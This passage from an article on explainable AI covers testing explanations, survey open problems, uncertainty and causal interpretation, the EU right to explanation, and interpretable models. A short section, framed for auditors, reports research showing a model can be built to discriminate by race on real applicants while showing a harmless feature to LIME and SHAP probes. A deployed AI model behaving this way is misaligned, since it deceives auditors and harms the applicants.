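With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, about 20,000 queries give over 90 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits narrow questions. Refused applicants often have such questions. For example, one may want to know whether paying off half of the card balance would be enough, and the bank can check by entering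 the new balance.

### Models built to mislead

All of these tests assume that nobody designed the model to defeat them. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that misleads LIME and SHAP. Both methods mostly query the model with artificial records, which often look different from real ones. A model can therefore discriminate by race on real applications but rely on a harmless feature for artificial ones. The explanations then list the harmless feature, which correctly describes how the model treats the artificial records but not how it treats applicants.

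A deletion test that uses similar artificial records could miss the deception too. An auditor is safer comparing the model's decisions for real applicants who differ mainly in race. Replacing absent features with realistic values also makes the artificial records harder to tell apart from real ones. Sarpong and Commey add that heatmaps are vulnerable, since researchers have produced arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the predictions.

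### Agreement as a remedy

If no test can show which explanation is right, an analyst might try to remove the disagreement by averaging the scores from several methods. This reduces random error if the methods estimate the same quantity, but otherwise the average may have no clear meaning. For the earlier cubic function, averaging the plain gradient's slope of −2.25 with SmoothGrad's +0.75 gives −0.75, which doesn't describe either neighbourhood.

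Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Training minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error and a penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The penalty depends on the correlations between the two methods' scores and between their rankings.

On Californian house-price data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, it rose from 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, to 79 per cent. Accuracy on an electricity-price dataset fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets tested.

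Agreement probably rises because training pushes the model towards a straight line, where the gradient is the same everywhere. That may be an advantage, since the choice of neighbourhood then matters less. But the bank got this agreement by changing its model, so it has learned nothing about which explanation of the old model was right. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not by itself make a model more interpretable.

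Methods can also agree on a score that does not answer the applicant's question. With one feature and the same baseline, every complete method gives models A, B and C a score of +4, whatever would happen if the applicant paid down their cards. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every test case in all 27 models that Spieker and colleagues kept. They could not tell whether that feature dominates all the models or whether LIME makes different models look alike.

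## The open problems named by the field's surveys

Five surveys published between 2020 and 2026 list the field's open problems, and four of the five lists include the lack of an accepted way to test an explanation. The lists otherwise differ a good deal, mainly because the researchers work on different kinds of model.

In 2020, Molnar and colleagues named uncertainty, causal interpretation, dependent features and the lack of a definition of interpretability as open problems. Rudin and colleagues set ten challenges in 2021, nearly all about building interpretable models. Three are better algorithms for small trees, scoring systems and additive models. Another three concern networks for images and other raw data, which should reason from similar past cases or keep each concept in a separate place, with or without labelled examples of the concepts. The other four are undistorted plots of data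 with many features, models that obey physical or causal laws, ways to explore the Rashomon set, and interpretable systems that learn by trial and error.

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, list 28 problems in nine categories, from explaining language models to stopping people from abusing explanations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how to split a neural network's internals into parts, describe what each part does and check the description. The most recent survey is *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, in which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) count what researchers publish and ask practitioners what they need.

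| Problem | Surveys that name it | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of interpretability | 2020, 2024, 2026 | no agreed definition, but some precise narrow ones |
| Uncertainty of explanations | 2020 | intervals exist for some scores |
| Causal interpretation | 2020, 2021, 2024 | conditions known, but data alone rarely confirm them |
| Dependent features | 2020 | effects of each masking rule understood, choice still disputed |
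| Evaluation | 2020, 2024, 2025, 2026 | many tests, which can contradict one another |
| Audience and practical use | 2020, 2024, 2026 | legal duties clearer, user studies still rare |
| Building interpretable models | 2021 | fast algorithms for small trees, nothing comparable for language models |
| Internals of networks | 2021, 2024, 2025 | the right units disputed, circuits not unique |

### Many methods, few definitions

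Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out 617 papers on explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each:

| What the paper contains | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A practical effect of explanations, demonstrated or only discussed | 76% |
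| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation measure | 17% |
| A formal definition of what the explanation should achieve | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The smaller figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. The table gives little support to the complaint that few papers deal with applications, since three-quarters of the papers at least discuss one. That complaint comes partly from experience. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Srinivas recalls helping to organise a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explanations that received surprisingly few papers about them.

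The same team questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and together they had used 16 techniques. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately. The team acknowledges that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

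Moshkovitz and colleagues defend their call for foundations against the objection that deep learning produced working methods long before it had a theory. They argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because its predictions kept getting better, and that explanation research has none. Srinivas hopes for a common challenge like the ImageNet contest, but the joint paper does not recommend a single benchmark for everything, since a good explanation for an engineer may be useless to an applicant.

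### What "interpretable" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the term. Some researchers meant that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, while others meant only that each part of the model had a meaning. A linear regression on thousands of heavily processed features fails both tests, so Lipton rejected the claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

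A year later, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person in understandable terms. They thought people need it when they cannot specify everything they want from a model. For example, a bank cannot list every way a loan model might be unfair, so it cannot test for all of them, but someone who understands the model may notice a problem the tests missed. Their definition leaves open who has to understand what. They proposed settling this case by case, ideally by testing explanations on experts doing their real work.

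Longo and colleagues describe two camps that have formed since. One considers a general definition impossible or unnecessary, while the other keeps proposing definitions. Longo and colleagues join the second camp, but ask each author to at least explain how they use the word. Rudin and colleagues are closer to the first camp, and compare interpretability to predictive performance, which researchers measure in dozens of ways without needing one best measure. Sharkey and colleagues make claims of understanding testable by defining it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

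Pablo Barceló and colleagues made a more formal proposal in 2020. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions with less work. Their results for models with yes-or-no features include these, where "hard" means that no efficient general method is known:

| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
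|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | easy | hard | hard |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give the same decision? | hard | easy | hard |

Suppose a bank refuses anyone with 7 or more risk points, and an applicant has 5 for a delinquency, 3 for heavy card use, 2 for a short credit file and 1 for a recent move. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal, the bank adds the largest numbers first. The delinquency and the card use give 8 points, so two facts are enough. In a decision tree, the facts tested on the applicant's path to a leaf also guarantee the decision, but a smaller set of facts might be enough. Finding the smallest set can take a very long time in a large tree.

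Neural networks do worst on this definition, as most people would expect. Linear models do better than trees on some questions and worse on others, so even a precise definition does not establish which of the two is more interpretable overall. The definition also measures how much work a computer needs to answer the questions, rather than how much a person needs. A linear model with 10,000 features counts as easy on the first two questions, though nobody could comprehend the whole model.

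Moshkovitz and colleagues see the same gap inside individual methods. LIME's user, for instance, has to set the width of the neighbourhood without being told what aspect of an explanation the width is meant to control. They consider counterfactuals a better example to follow, because finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is a definite goal. That goal is definite only once someone has chosen how to measure the size of a change.

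Philosophers disagree about whether a false explanation can give understanding. Longo and colleagues contrast the traditional view that only true explanations can with views that a distorted account may be enough. On the traditional view, a small decision tree that imitates a neural network gives no understanding of the cases where the two differ. Someone who holds one of the other views could accept the tree as a useful simplification, as a physics student accepts a frictionless slope.

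### How sure is an importance score?

An importance score is an estimate from data, but many methods report it without any measure of uncertainty. Molnar and colleagues warned in 2020 that this can lead to mistakes statisticians have long known about, such as testing many features without adjusting for the number of tests. If 20 features are all useless and an analyst tests each one separately with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent.

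A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a score. Suppose a bank shuffles income among 1,000 test borrowers. The model now misclassifies 55 borrowers it had classified correctly, and corrects 25 of its earlier mistakes. The error rate rises by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The change in each borrower's error count is +1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error of the average is 0.28/√1,000, or 0.9 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points, so the bank can be fairly confident that this model relies on income.

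A scientist may instead want to know whether models trained on such data generally rely on income. Retraining then becomes a second source of chance. In 2021 Christoph Molnar, Timo Freiesleben and colleagues proposed intervals that include it. The analyst splits the data at random m times, each time training a new model on one part and measuring importance on the other. The interval is

average ± t · s · √(1/m + n_test/n_train)

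Here s is the standard deviation of the m scores, t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the n's are the sizes of the two parts. The second term under the root corrects for overlap between the training sets, which makes the models more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. Without this correction, the interval would be too narrow.

Suppose five models trained on 80 per cent of the data give importances of 3.0, 1.0, 5.0, 1.5 and 4.5 points. The average is again 3.0, s is 1.77 and t is 2.78. The uncorrected interval is 0.8 to 5.2, and the correction widens it to −0.3 to 6.3, which includes zero. The bank's own model almost certainly uses income, but five retrained models are too few to show that such models generally do.

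Researchers have also developed uncertainty estimates for Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation. None of these estimates accounts for the choices an analyst makes before the calculation. An analyst who switches from marginal to conditional masking may get a score far outside the original uncertainty interval, because the two rules estimate different quantities.

### When a score says something about causes

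Molnar and colleagues illustrate the causal problem with a weather forecast. Today's weather affects tomorrow's, but suppose a model's only input is whether the ground is wet. Wet ground is a useful feature because it usually means it rained today. It would be a mistake to conclude that wet ground causes rain.

Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent after a rainy day and 20 per cent after a dry one, and only rain wets the ground in the training data. The model learns to predict a 60 per cent chance of rain when the ground is wet and 20 per cent when it is dry. If someone hoses down a garden on a dry day, the model's prediction rises from 20 to 60 per cent, but the real chance of rain stays at 20 per cent. An attribution that credits wet ground for the higher prediction correctly explains the model's output but would be wrong as an explanation of the weather.

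Every effect that an analyst finds by changing a model's input is causal in the sense that the input changed the output. Reading it as an effect in the world takes further assumptions. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out when a partial dependence plot supports such a reading. Its formula has the same form as a standard one for the effect of setting a feature X to the value v:

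E[Y if X is set to v] = Σ over r of P(r) · E[Y given X = v and R = r]

R stands for the other features. The formula averages over everyone's other features, as partial dependence does. It gives the causal effect only if the other features account for whatever influences both X and the outcome, X doesn't influence any of them, and the model's predictions are accurate, including for unusual combinations of features.

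The weather model fails the first of these conditions because it leaves out today's weather. Adding that feature would help, provided the data include some dry days with wet ground, for example because of sprinklers. The model could then learn that wet ground makes no difference once today's weather is known, and the plot for wet ground would be flat.

Loan models often fail the condition that the feature being explained must not influence the other features. If heavy card use makes people miss payments, and missed payments lead to default, then a plot for card use that holds missed payments fixed leaves out the effect card use has through them. It is therefore risky to read a whole list of scores causally, because when one feature influences another, the conditions fail for the first even if they hold for the second. Epidemiologists call the same mistake in reading regression tables the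 Table 2 fallacy.

The data usually cannot confirm these conditions, because the conditions concern unmeasured influences and the direction of cause and effect. Longo and colleagues write that finding causal relationships from observational data is extremely difficult, and suggest drawing on recorded expert knowledge about how the world works. In the pneumonia study, too, explaining why asthma appeared to lower the risk of death required people who knew the hospitals.

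A causal claim about a model can be true even when the matching claim about the world is false. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant, "Your predicted risk would fall if you closed this account." That may be true of the model even if closing the account would make the applicant no more likely to repay, in which case the applicant might get the loan and then default. An adviser who wants to help the applicant stay out of debt needs to know whether closing the account would make repayment more likely.

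### Explanations for whom

Longo and colleagues point out that a data scientist may want to improve a loan model, a regulator may want to check whether it is fair, and an applicant may want to learn why the bank refused them. Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned, 20 wanted to find patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to find faults in models. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to the intended users.

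Trust is a doubtful goal because an explanation can persuade people of something false. Longo and colleagues describe how a doctor may reject correct advice because the explanation seems poor, or accept wrong advice because it seems convincing. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model need not create trust, because it lets people decide whether to trust it and they may well decide not to.

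The law is most specific about the person affected by a decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian credit case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how widely a company, a technical expert and a court can disagree about an explanation. The credit agency had told the customer only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy, although the mobile operator had refused her because of her score. The city authority still considered the agency's duty fulfilled.

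An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose much more: the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the exact ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice confirmed her right to an explanation, but ruled that neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that right. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complicated. If the agency's real profile of her differed from the one it had described, it must also explain the difference.

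If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to the CJEU press release. The GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The ruling calls for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so reasons taken from a rough approximation of the model would be hard to defend. It does not specify how to choose among several faithful explanations, or which changes to describe if a company explains a result by showing how different data would have changed it. A company could still pick the explanations or changes that suit it.

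Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one. Article 86 can cover a loan officer's decision based on a model's score, whereas the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns decisions made solely by automated means.

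It is unclear when Article 86 will start to help loan applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Act now applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the exceptions do include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For listed uses, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027, according to an online copy of *Article 113*, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among those uses.

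Read literally, the right to an explanation already exists, but the category of systems it depends on does not yet apply, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Even then, under Eduverse's text, operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date are exempt until they significantly change the design. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old model might therefore fall outside Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still cover its fully automated refusals.

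### Better explanations or fewer black boxes

The surveys disagree most about whether to explain black boxes at all. Rudin and colleagues object that most researchers try to explain black boxes without first checking whether an interpretable model would be as accurate. They argue that explanations can make matters worse by giving black boxes unwarranted authority. They accept a black box for advertising, because little is at stake, and for outlining the chambers of a heart, because a doctor can check and correct the outline.

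Longo and colleagues focus more on repairing the explanations. To address the weaknesses of attribution methods, they suggest combining several in a portfolio, where the methods would "negotiate, like in a market" until they reach a majority view or a list of hypotheses, each with its plausibility. A list would at least keep the conflicting answers visible, whereas in a majority vote three methods with the same unsuitable baseline could outvote one with a better baseline. They also mention directly readable models as a way to avoid some of these problems.

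The positions have moved closer. Rudin and Lesia Semenova, who both worked on the 2021 list, also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which favors interpretable models where they are feasible but accepts that for language models and other large networks, explanations produced after training are often the only tools available. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods claimed to help particular users, but exempt research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding.

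As an example of what such research can find, Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Someone searching the network for the steps of ordinary addition would not have found them.

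Sharkey and colleagues also stated in 2025 that networks do not naturally divide into neurons. The studies of single neurons in 2026 have put that claim in doubt, so even the first step of their programme, deciding what the parts are, remains open. Unlike researchers studying language models, a bank choosing a loan model can train an additive model on the same records as an alternative and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using it.
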